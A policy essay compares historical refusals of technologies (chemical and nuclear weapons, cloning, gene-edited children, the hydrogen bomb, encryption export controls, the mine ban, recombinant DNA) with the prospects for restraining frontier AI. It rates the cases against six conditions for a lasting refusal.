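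In Ukraine, Russian troops have dropped tear gas grenades from drones to drive soldiers out of their trenches and into the open, where they are easier to shoot. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed in November 2024 that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained the tear gas CS, though it did not say who was responsible. The United States and the Dutch and German intelligence services have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies all this and accuses Ukraine of doing the same. By mid-2025, Ukraine had counted about 9,000 chemical attacks.

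These attacks have caused far less outrage than the sarin attacks in Syria. They have killed few people directly, and tear gas is a borderline case under the taboo. The convention forbids it in war, but police forces use it legally, so people are unlikely to find it shocking, according to *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026). Russia has been using gas where it helps and where the taboo is least clear. This is roughly what one would expect if the taboo still has some force but armies will use gas for military advantage when doing so brings little shame.

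### Nuclear weapons

In 1945 there was no taboo on nuclear weapons. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo and many other Japanese cities, and most officials saw the atomic bomb as a more efficient way of doing the same thing. The burden of proof fell on those who doubted that the United States should use it. Tannenwald measures the strength of a taboo by who bears this burden, and finds that over the following decades it shifted to those who wanted to use nuclear weapons.

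Attitudes toward the atomic bomb had begun to change by the Korean War. In November 1950, a State Department official warned that the world would react far worse to atomic bombs than to conventional ones, even if the military results were identical, because people had come to see the atomic bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". President Harry Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he might use it, and the British prime minister hurried to Washington to find out more. The American government eventually decided against using it.

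The taboo was only one reason the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea. It had few bombs and wanted to keep them for a war in Europe, and its top generals saw few good targets in Korea. They also worried that the bomb would frighten enemies less if it failed to win the war. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded the American-led forces from April 1951, later called using nuclear weapons "the ultimate in immorality" except in retaliation or for national survival. But in 1951 he had authority to use them if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

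Some of Tannenwald's strongest moral quotations also come from long after the war. Ridgway's is from a book published in 1967. Dean Rusk, a senior diplomat during the war, said in an interview decades later that destroying Chinese cities would have left Americans with "the mark of Cain". By then, moral objections to the bomb were much more respectable, which may have affected how both men remembered the war. The warning from 1950 is better evidence because an official wrote it at the time. It shows that officials expected other people to be horrified, but not that they themselves thought the bomb was wrong.

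Later cases are harder to explain by fear of nuclear retaliation or a shortage of bombs. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. None of these opponents could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald argues that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation for the whole pattern, though not all of it, and this seems right.

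### What people say in surveys

The political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the nuclear taboo in 2013. They asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy it with nuclear or conventional weapons, and either would kill the same number of civilians. About 19% preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of success, but just over half did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance. If most respondents had ruled out nuclear weapons on principle, the odds would have made much less difference.

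Sagan and Valentino's next experiment, published in 2017, recreated the choice that Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, and an American invasion had stalled after 10,000 American deaths. The president could fight on, which would kill another 20,000 Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) gives the results for three versions of the bombing.

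| Type of strike | Iranian civilians killed | Share who preferred it to fighting on |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 47.7% |

About 59% said they would approve if the president ordered either of the nuclear strikes, whatever they themselves preferred.

The first two rows give a rough measure of *K*. The number of deaths is the same in both, so the difference of about 11 percentage points is the support the strike lost because it was nuclear. People objected to nuclear weapons, but most did not treat the objection as absolute.

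Another version added a peace deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader as a religious figure without political power. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that 41.1% chose the deal and 40.3% still chose the nuclear strike. Many people therefore supported the bomb even when there was another way to save American soldiers. Preble suspects they wanted revenge, which would fit a scenario in which Iran was the attacker.

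*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a follow-up with 2,957 Americans that varied how many American soldiers would die if the war continued, from 100 to 40,000. Even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as that number rose. A strike that reduced American deaths from 8,000 to zero got more support than one that reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000, though both would save 8,000 soldiers. Some people who were appalled by a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians accepted it once they saw it beside one that would kill 2 million. If a taboo had ruled out nuclear strikes for these people, adding a worse one should not have made the first acceptable.

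An experiment that compared several kinds of weapon gives better evidence for a taboo. Allison and colleagues showed 1,046 Americans pairs of military strikes in which the weapon, the civilian deaths and the effectiveness varied at random. Deaths mattered most, but people also cared about the weapon itself. They liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They often chose a strike with a more acceptable weapon even though it would kill more people or was less likely to work, so the low usefulness of the other weapons can't explain their choices.

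Surveys also can't show what a president would do. The public has never had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, while leaders have had many opportunities since 1945 and have always declined. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that the theory behind this survey research is flawed in ways that make it a poor guide to past and future non-use. Soldiers would have to carry out a nuclear attack, and a researcher at the academic blog Lawyers, Guns & Money reports that American troops and veterans are about as likely as other Americans to consider such attacks on populated areas unlawful. But presidents do respond to public opinion, and the surveys suggest that it might not restrain them much in a long and bloody war.

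### Cloned and gene-edited children

Public reaction to human cloning came much closer to a strict taboo. Ten days after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and also asked private laboratories to hold off. The biotechnology industry's main association agreed immediately. In Gallup's polls since then, about one in ten Americans has called cloning humans morally acceptable.

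People found it much harder to agree on why cloning a child was wrong than on whether it was. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) describes how Clinton's bioethics commission called it morally unacceptable but struggled to settle the ethical questions. The commission therefore relied mainly on the danger to the child's health. That reason gets weaker as the technique gets safer, which is when a ban would have more cloning to prevent.

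The line was also hard to write into law. Scientists wanted to clone human cells for medical research, which involves making a cloned embryo but not a child. Drug companies and researchers helped to defeat a US Senate bill that would have banned this as well, and Congress has never passed a general ban on human cloning. Many American states and other countries did pass bans. Herzog and Parson point out that some of these laws defined cloning by the method used for Dolly, so they did not cover newer methods.

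The United Nations had the same trouble. Nearly every government wanted to forbid cloning children, but they gave up on a treaty because they could not agree about cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly instead voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a non-binding declaration against all human cloning that it judged incompatible with human dignity.

Anders Sandberg's view that hardly anyone wanted to clone people is still a serious alternative to the taboo as an explanation. Editing the genes of embryos is a better test of whether a taboo can stop a technology, because more people might want it. It could in principle free a family from an inherited disease, though most couples at risk can already have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. The child's descendants can inherit the edits.

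In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics already had a simpler way to prevent fathers from passing it on. He Jiankui told a conference in Hong Kong that he felt proud. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019, a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos. A survey of 106 countries by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, published in 2020, found 75 that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that expressly allowed it.

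The punishment of He Jiankui probably strengthened the prohibition for a while, much as Price argues that the outcry over Syria strengthened the one on chemical weapons. But the objection is no longer as widely shared. In 2025, at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they were working towards safe embryo editing to prevent disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million. In May of that year, three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies had called for a ten-year international moratorium on using the technique to make babies.

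Both start-ups say they will do research before anyone tries to have a child this way, so neither has broken the taboo. But they advertise what they hope to do, whereas Syria denied using sarin. When a company can openly raise money for a forbidden activity, people have stopped treating it as unthinkable and started arguing about whether it is safe enough.

### Whether people think superintelligence is wrong

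By that standard, there is hardly any taboo on frontier AI. Leading companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and Meta named a division after it in 2025. More than a billion people use AI, many of them for schoolwork or office work that few people consider shameful. The burden of proof is mostly on those who want to stop development, as it was on the few officials who had doubts about the atomic bomb in 1945.

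In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The group is unusually broad, which matters because a taboo has to be shared by people who disagree about most other things. But the statement calls for the prohibition to last only until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. These conditions concern safety and consent, and someone who thought superintelligence wrong in itself would want the ban to continue even after both were met.

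The institute's poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn has the same limitation. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64% includes both people who would welcome a safe superintelligence and people who would reject any superintelligence, so the poll doesn't measure how many consider the technology wrong. But the result shows that a pause could be popular even without a taboo against the technology.

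Religious leaders might supply the missing moral argument. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is partly about AI. According to Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, it warns that AI must not erode human dignity, above all in war and in decisions about human life. An encyclical is among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching, and the Catholic Church has more than a billion members. But "human dignity" is a much vaguer standard than the Vatican's 1987 declaration that cloning a human being is contrary to the moral law. It is easy to tell whether a doctor has cloned a child, but Catholics could sincerely disagree about whether a chatbot erodes human dignity.

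Few people have joined street protests against AI. PauseAI (2026), a campaign group, says that more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February 2026, and calls this the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. About a million people demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982. The London marchers also differed among themselves in their aims. PauseAI wants to stop frontier development because of the risk of losing control, while its partner Pull the Plug campaigns against the harm that existing products do. A coalition like this can grow quickly, but its members don't yet agree on what should be forbidden.

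The nuclear case suggests that opinion could change fast. In 1945, about 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, but five years later American officials worried about the world's disgust. By 2015, approval had fallen to 45%. However, people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and very few had any use for nuclear weapons in daily life. For opinion to turn against frontier AI, people who rely on AI at work would have to condemn something close to what they do every day.

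### A narrower prohibition

A taboo might form more easily around one kind of AI. In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and two partners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. The signatories asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. As of early December, governments have not done so. To keep the coalition broad, the organisers left out the word "extinction" and did not endorse any particular red line, though they gave examples.

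Some of the examples have the clear line that a taboo needs. One would forbid letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, a rule that the organisers say the United States and China have already accepted in principle. Another would forbid weapons that kill without meaningful human control, the kind of rule Amir prefers to a pause. But a company could follow both rules and still train a superintelligence. A strong taboo on killer robots might even make other frontier AI seem more acceptable by comparison, as the nuclear taboo may have done for conventional bombing.

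A ban on AI that improves itself without human direction is a better candidate for restraining frontier development. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes a version that covers systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Such a ban is easy to explain, and people already have moral language for it from stories about creations that escape their makers. Ordinary users would not have to give up or feel ashamed of anything they now do. The ban would also come closer than the other red lines to forbidding superintelligence, since one of the organisers describes self-improvement as a precursor to it.

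It is hard to say when self-improvement has happened. A reader who commented on the call noted that AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate other models, and that some ordinary training methods could count as a kind of self-improvement. If the rule covered only fully autonomous improvement, a company could have an employee approve each step without understanding it, and the reader doubted that this would slow development much. If AI systems proposed 1,000 changes to the next model each day, one employee working eight hours would have about 29 seconds to approve each change. Most people would say that no human was really directing this, but they would disagree about whether 100 changes a day, or ten, was acceptable. The rule is therefore closer to Schelling's "some gas" than to "no gas", because people would have to agree on how much to allow.

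Self-improvement would also be hard to see. Journalists can photograph people killed by gas, and people can meet a cloned or edited child. With self-improving AI, as with the Hugging Face attack, most of the evidence would be on a company's servers, and outsiders might need an expert to tell them whether it showed anything wrong.

The taboo could instead be against breaking the rules, so the public would not have to judge technical details. AI Impacts compares this to nuclear power, where a company that built a reactor in violation of safety rules would ruin its reputation, even in countries that favor nuclear power. If a regulator decided how much human direction AI research needed, people could condemn a company for ignoring the regulator without knowing what its models had done. But this taboo needs a law first, and it would be only as strict as that law.

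Researchers could also refuse a technology themselves, as climate scientists did for years when they avoided studying geoengineering. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a major climate journal broke that taboo, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years. It doubts the same approach would work for AI, where much research already exists and many people have built careers on it. A taboo on unsupervised self-improvement has better prospects than one on all AI research, as long as few careers depend on that work. Similarly, the delegates at The Hague in 1899 found it easy to ban gas shells because no army had any.

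## Successful refusals, failed attempts and frontier AI compared

None of the best-known refusals fully met all six conditions, and several have lasted for decades while badly failing one or two. The table rates fourteen historical cases and frontier AI. "High" always means the condition favoured refusal, so "high" under "little forgone" means those who refused gave up little. Where possible, the ratings describe the time when people were still deciding. They are rough, and many could reasonably be one step higher or lower. A local refusal covers one country or region, and a partial one has had important exceptions.

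| Case | Few actors | Detectable | Little forgone | Traceable harm | Substitutes | Taboo | Reach and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further nuclear arsenals | Middle | High | Low | High | Middle | Middle | Worldwide, partial |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | High | High | High | High | High | Low | Worldwide, partial until 1980, complete since |
| Supersonic airliners over the United States | High | High | High | High | High | Low | Local, almost complete |
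| Solar geoengineering | Middle | High | Middle | Low | Middle | Middle | Worldwide, almost complete |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Middle | Middle | Middle | Low | High | Middle | Local, partial |
| Nuclear power in Italy and Germany | High | High | Middle | High | High | Middle | Local, complete |
| CFCs | High | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle | Low | Worldwide, almost complete |
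| Chemical weapons | Low | Middle | Middle | High | Middle | High | Worldwide, partial |
| Biological weapons | Low | Low | Middle | Low | High | High | Worldwide, partial |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Low | High | High | High | Middle | Worldwide, almost complete |
| Cloned children | Low | Middle | High | Middle | High | High | Worldwide, complete as far as anyone knows |
| Anti-personnel mines, before 2022 | Low | Middle | Middle | High | Middle | High | Worldwide, partial, now coming apart |
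| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | High | Middle | Low | Middle | High | Low | Failed |
| American encryption exports, 1990s | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Failed |
| **Frontier AI, December 2026** | Middle | Middle | Low | Middle | Low | Low | Undecided |

Only five of the worldwide refusals are now complete or nearly so: cloned children, blinding lasers, CFCs, geoengineering and nuclear tests in the atmosphere. None of the five rates low on either forgone benefit or substitutes, but frontier AI rates low on both. This is bad news for anyone who thinks a single powerful AI system could endanger everybody, because preventing that would take a worldwide and nearly complete refusal.

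Successes can show that a refusal didn't need some condition. Only failures can show that a condition wasn't enough.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American physicists and officials wanted to respond with a far larger weapon, then called the "Super". In this design, an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and adding more deuterium would increase the size of the explosion without limit.

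Over a weekend in October 1949, the General Advisory Committee, the US government's main scientific advisers on nuclear weapons, considered whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present still opposed an all-out effort, because a bomb that could devastate hundreds of square miles would inevitably kill huge numbers of civilians (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

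They disagreed about what to do instead. Six of them wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the Super. They hoped this would set an example, and thought that if the Soviet Union used such a bomb anyway, retaliating with America's large stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective as using a Super. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They expected the United States could probably detect a rival's test without sending in inspectors.

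The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, shows the five commissioners split three to two against proceeding. They agreed on most of the facts. The bomb had no apparent peaceful use, and by 1956 it might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy. But the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time. Gordon Dean, one of the two dissenters, argued that renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly.

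On 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting, Truman decided to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, described the meeting in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. His three advisers nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice. *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) announced the same day that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy.

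Some invented values show how a president could dislike the bomb and still build it. Suppose Truman valued a world without hydrogen bombs at 0, one where only the United States had them at −5, one where both countries had them at −20, and one where only the Soviet Union had them at −100. Let *q* be the chance that the Soviet Union builds the bomb whatever the United States does. Refusing is better only if

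−100*q* > −20*q* − 5(1 − *q*)

which requires *q* to be below about 6%. Truman's advisers assumed that the Soviet Union was already going ahead.

They were right. *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) dates the Soviet crash programme to June 1948, sixteen months before Oppenheimer's committee met. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, wrote in 1989 that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or stupidity and exploited it.

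Sakharov's view is strong evidence against the promise the six advisers wanted, but weaker evidence against the proposal by Fermi and Rabi, which Bundy develops into a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Neither country could be sure that a design worked without exploding it, and each could detect a large explosion from outside the other's borders. A test ban could therefore have lowered *q* without inspectors on Soviet soil. But nobody suggested it to Truman. Only a few people knew about the debate, and they had divided into hostile camps for and against the bomb. Bundy argues that someone should have asked Stalin to accept a ban, but he does not claim that Stalin would have agreed.

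The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb of a different design in August 1953, and one similar to the American design in November 1955. Bundy cites the physicist Herbert York's conclusion that even if the United States had waited for the first Soviet test before starting, it would have had time to catch up. Bundy finds this technically convincing, but thinks any president who waited would have suffered terrible political damage. Coffey, in *Building the hydrogen bomb*, argues that restraint would only have delayed the weapon. He may well be right, though the two countries could have used a delay of several years to negotiate.

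### Export controls on encryption

The American government let people use encryption of any strength within the country. But it classed encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. For much of the 1990s, these licences were easy to get only for products with short keys, usually 40 bits.

Anyone without the key has to try the possible keys one by one. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley took three and a half hours to find a 40-bit key, using about 250 computers. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, so the same search would take 2⁸⁸ times as long, or about 10²³ years. Yet writing software that uses the longer key takes hardly any extra effort.

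This made the controls very hard to enforce. In 1991, the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the source code as a book, which anyone could legally export. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into working software.

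American companies complained that export limits lost them sales without keeping strong encryption from foreign buyers, since foreign companies sold it too. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. People were also beginning to shop and bank online, which is unsafe without encryption. The government had tried a compromise in 1993, a chip that would encrypt phone calls but let officials with legal authorisation recover the key. Hardly anyone outside the government wanted it. In January 2000, the government allowed companies to export most consumer products with keys of any length after a single review.

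The export controls lacked all six conditions, so we can't tell from their failure which condition mattered most. But several conditions failed for the same reason. People could easily copy the code, which increased the number of capable actors and made violations nearly impossible to detect. The same is true of open-weight AI models.

The controls still had effects. Many people abroad used web browsers with 40-bit keys for years, which presumably made their messages easier for American intelligence agencies to read. Some of the old weak encryption stayed in use long after the rules changed. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using it.

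### The withdrawals from the mine treaty

Until recently, the ban on anti-personnel mines looked like one of the more secure bans on a weapon. The 1997 treaty forbids its members to make, store, use or transfer mines that explode when a person sets them off. It had 166 members, but the United States, Russia and China were not among them. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that even the United States had avoided using such mines, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002.

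The war in Ukraine made mines more valuable to Russia's neighbours. In 2023, Russian minefields helped stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive along a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long. Delval and Rogers (2026) explain in *Legality and Reality* that mines slow attackers and steer them towards places where artillery and drones can hit them. This is especially useful to a small country that expects a larger army to invade.

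In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence said that military threats to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased. Finland also decided to leave. The three Baltic exits took effect in December 2025 and Finland's on 10 January 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* (2026). Brussels Signal (2025) gave 20 February 2026 as the date for Poland's exit. LRT (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to order tens of thousands of anti-personnel mines.

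The treaty's withdrawal rule gave these countries a reason to hurry. A member can normally leave six months after giving notice, but a member at war must stay until the war ends. Delval and Rogers argue that the five left while they still lawfully could. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members refused to accept the suspension. The rule should help a ban survive a war, but it also encourages worried members to leave before one starts. An AI agreement that forbade leaving during a crisis could have the same problem.

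Mines were as cruel in 2025 as in 1997, and they still mostly harmed civilians. The main change was that the five countries thought they would lose more by going without them. But military value can't be the whole explanation, because Norway also borders Russia and decided in 2025 to stay in the treaty. Norway had helped lead the campaign for the ban and hosted the final negotiations, so its government may have found leaving harder to justify.

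The five countries make up only 3% of the treaty's members, but other governments may follow their example. Abramson also reports that the American defence secretary ordered a new policy in December 2025 that would let commanders use mines anywhere in the world.

### Which conditions are necessary or sufficient

If a condition were necessary, no refusal could last without it. Five of the six fail this test:

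- **Taboo:** hardly anyone thought supersonic airliners or CFCs were wrong in themselves.
- **Few capable actors:** dozens of countries could make chemical weapons or blinding lasers.
- **Traceable harm:** Europeans refused genetically modified crops without proof that the crops had hurt anyone.
- **Modest forgone benefit:** most governments that considered building nuclear weapons went without them, despite giving up a great deal.
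- **Detectable violations:** governments have largely kept the ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors.

Substitutes are the exception, since none of the lasting refusals rates low on them. The pattern could be real, because people who get most of the benefit from a substitute have less reason to return to the refused technology. But geoengineering rates "middle" only if sea walls and emission cuts count as partial substitutes for cooling the planet. A stricter judge could rate it low, in which case the pattern would not hold.

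Some of these conditions aren't sufficient, because refusals that met them failed or lost members. The attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb failed even though only two countries were likely to build it soon and the advisers considered atomic bombs a good substitute. Mines caused visible harm and carried a strong taboo, but five members left the ban. Detectable violations aren't sufficient either. In the 1930s, the major naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Any violation would be obvious, but both Germany and the United States broke the rule in the Second World War.

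Modest forgone benefit is the only condition without a clear counterexample, partly because a technology that hardly anyone wants rarely spreads despite a ban. The mine ban also shows that a benefit can stay modest for decades and then grow within a few years.

### How the conditions compensate for one another

An actor holds back when its private gain is smaller than its expected penalty and its own moral objection combined. Good substitutes lower the gain. A taboo strengthens the objection and, if others share the taboo, increases the penalty. Visible harm makes voters more willing to support punishment, and punishment is easier to organise when there are few actors.

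Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. Many laboratories might be able to clone a child, but they have little to gain and would face widespread disgust. There was almost no taboo against CFCs, so refusing them relied on substitutes and trade penalties. Nuclear weapons are very valuable to some governments, but building them takes years, and other countries can usually detect the effort and punish it.

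Detection and punishment can't fully replace each other, because deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Suppose an actor with no moral objection would gain 40. If the chance of detection is 50%, a penalty of 100 is more than enough to deter it. If that chance falls to 10%, the penalty has to exceed 400, and if it keeps falling, the required penalty eventually becomes too large to threaten believably.

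The expected gain from frontier AI is large and there is little moral objection to it, so refusing it would require good detection and severe penalties, much as nuclear non-proliferation does. Penalties would be harder to enforce for AI because the two most powerful countries would have to restrain each other, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union enforced non-proliferation mostly against weaker countries.

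### Few cases, rated with hindsight

Six conditions with three possible ratings each give 729 (3⁶) combinations, and fourteen cases can cover at most fourteen of them. The cases also aren't independent, since four involve nuclear technology and many involve the same governments. Adding whaling and Antarctic mining, two of the twelve moratoria studied by Herzog and Parson, could change some of the patterns.

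Forgone benefit appears to predict failure best. Three of the fourteen cases rate low on it, including both failures. Two cases picked at random would both come from those three with a probability of 3 in 91, or about 3%. But anyone who checks six conditions has a good chance of finding a pattern by luck. Someone who already knows how each case ended may also unintentionally rate the benefit as larger in the cases that failed.

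The hydrogen bomb shows how easily that could happen. Most of Truman's scientific advisers thought it would add little to American strength. If the United States and the Soviet Union had both gone without it, historians might now describe it as a clumsy weapon that no general needed. Maas's survey for Verfassungsblog includes a real example, the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built it, and today it's hard to imagine that anyone was tempted to.

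Hindsight can also make a success look easier than it was. In 1987, CFCs deserved only a middle rating for traceable harm and for substitutes, because scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole and companies had not finished developing alternatives. Someone rating CFCs today would probably choose "high" for both.

The successes may not be permanent either. In 2021, almost anyone would have called the mine treaty a lasting refusal among its members. Some other refusals may look secure only because nobody has yet had a strong enough reason to break them.

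### Weapon, consumer product or general-purpose technology

People who disagree about whether societies could refuse frontier AI are often comparing it with different things.

If AI is like a weapon, the record of refusal is mixed but not hopeless. By Bleek's count, 31 countries at least explored nuclear weapons, and 21 of them (68%) never acquired any. But each of those countries decided for itself, whereas refusing frontier AI might require every leading developer to hold back at once. If each developer independently had a 68% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would is 31% with three developers and 2% with ten.

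Companies and voters can sometimes stop a consumer product without any agreement between rival armies. Europeans could keep genetically modified food out of their shops because shoppers had little use for it, and refrigerator makers could switch to other gases. But many people already rely on AI and would object to losing it.

The comparison with general-purpose technologies such as electricity is the most discouraging. All 24 of Suleyman's examples spread across the world, though the way he chose them made that almost certain. Hatz notes that many critics reject the comparison with nuclear weapons because AI is useful throughout the economy, it is harder to detect, and private companies play a larger part in developing it. Hatz replies that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ, because if a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI, it helps to know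 why.

Harrison accepts that AI may be as widely useful as electricity, but rejects the comparison because the developers are so different. This is a good point about who would have to stop, but it is less relevant to how badly customers and governments would want the developers to continue.

The right comparison depends on exactly what people would refuse. Giving up all AI would be like giving up electricity, which no modern society has done. Stopping the next large training run is more like refusing to build nuclear power stations, which Italy and Germany have done. A training run needs a large site, scarce equipment and a lot of money, so governments can control it in some of the ways they control weapons programmes. But the resulting model could be useful in almost every industry, so the pressure to build it is closer to the demand for a general-purpose technology. None of the historical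 cases quite combines these means of control with such broad demand.

### How frontier AI's ratings are changing

If "high" counts as two points, "middle" as one and "low" as zero, frontier AI scores 3 out of 12. The lasting refusals score between 5 and 10, and the hydrogen bomb scores 6. This method weights all the conditions equally, though they surely aren't equally important, and it doesn't separate the hydrogen bomb from several successes. Still, frontier AI scores lower than every case except encryption.

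Frontier AI's ratings are moving in different directions. The number of capable actors is likely to grow as training a model of a given ability takes fewer chips. Needing fewer chips also makes violations harder to detect, but better sensors and tracking of new chips could more than offset this as long as large training runs still need large data centres. The benefit forgone by refusing AI keeps growing as companies reorganise their work around it and borrow money in the expectation of better models.

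Some kinds of harm from frontier AI are becoming easier to trace. Investigators connected the attacks on Hugging Face and Medicare to a particular developer. Frontier AI still carries little taboo, though one could develop around AI that improves itself without human direction.

Substitutes may improve over time, because people could keep using any model released before a pause. A pause that starts later would therefore take less away from users. But the models they kept would also be more dangerous, and more helpful to anyone who wanted to break the agreement.

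The changes that help refusal are easier to undo than the ones that hurt it. Public concern about AI break-ins could fade within a year or two, as German fear of nuclear power seemed to fade between Chernobyl and Fukushima. But Barnett rated some of the changes that hurt refusal, including cheaper training methods, almost impossible to reverse.

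## Pauses by researchers, companies or a single government

Getting every leading AI developer to stop would probably require an agreement between the American and Chinese governments, which could take years to negotiate, but a laboratory, a company or a single government can stop its own work immediately. This doesn't restrain its rivals, but it prevents any harm the work itself might do, and it gives people time to write rules or fix a known fault. Occasionally it also persuades others to stop.

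Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. Some exist to assess and manage a risk, some mark a position in a conflict of principle, and some help the parties bargain. The purpose largely determines what should end the halt. People who stopped to understand a risk can start again once they have understood or contained it, whereas people who object on principle may never want to start again. Many proposals leave the purpose unclear. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, and most did not explain what good it would do, or how.

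### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

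In July 1974, Berg and ten other prominent researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories could not enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under containment. Precautions would be stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Researchers would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs.

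The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this advice into detailed guidelines in 1976. It began to relax them within three years, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Nobody had traced an illness to the technique. NIH scientists had also tested the original worry by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus.

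Several things made this halt easy to keep. The field was so small that the letter's signers knew many of the researchers who could do the experiments. Most of those researchers depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines without a new law. The halt was also short and did not affect most biology, so a researcher who complied lost only some months of work on a few projects.

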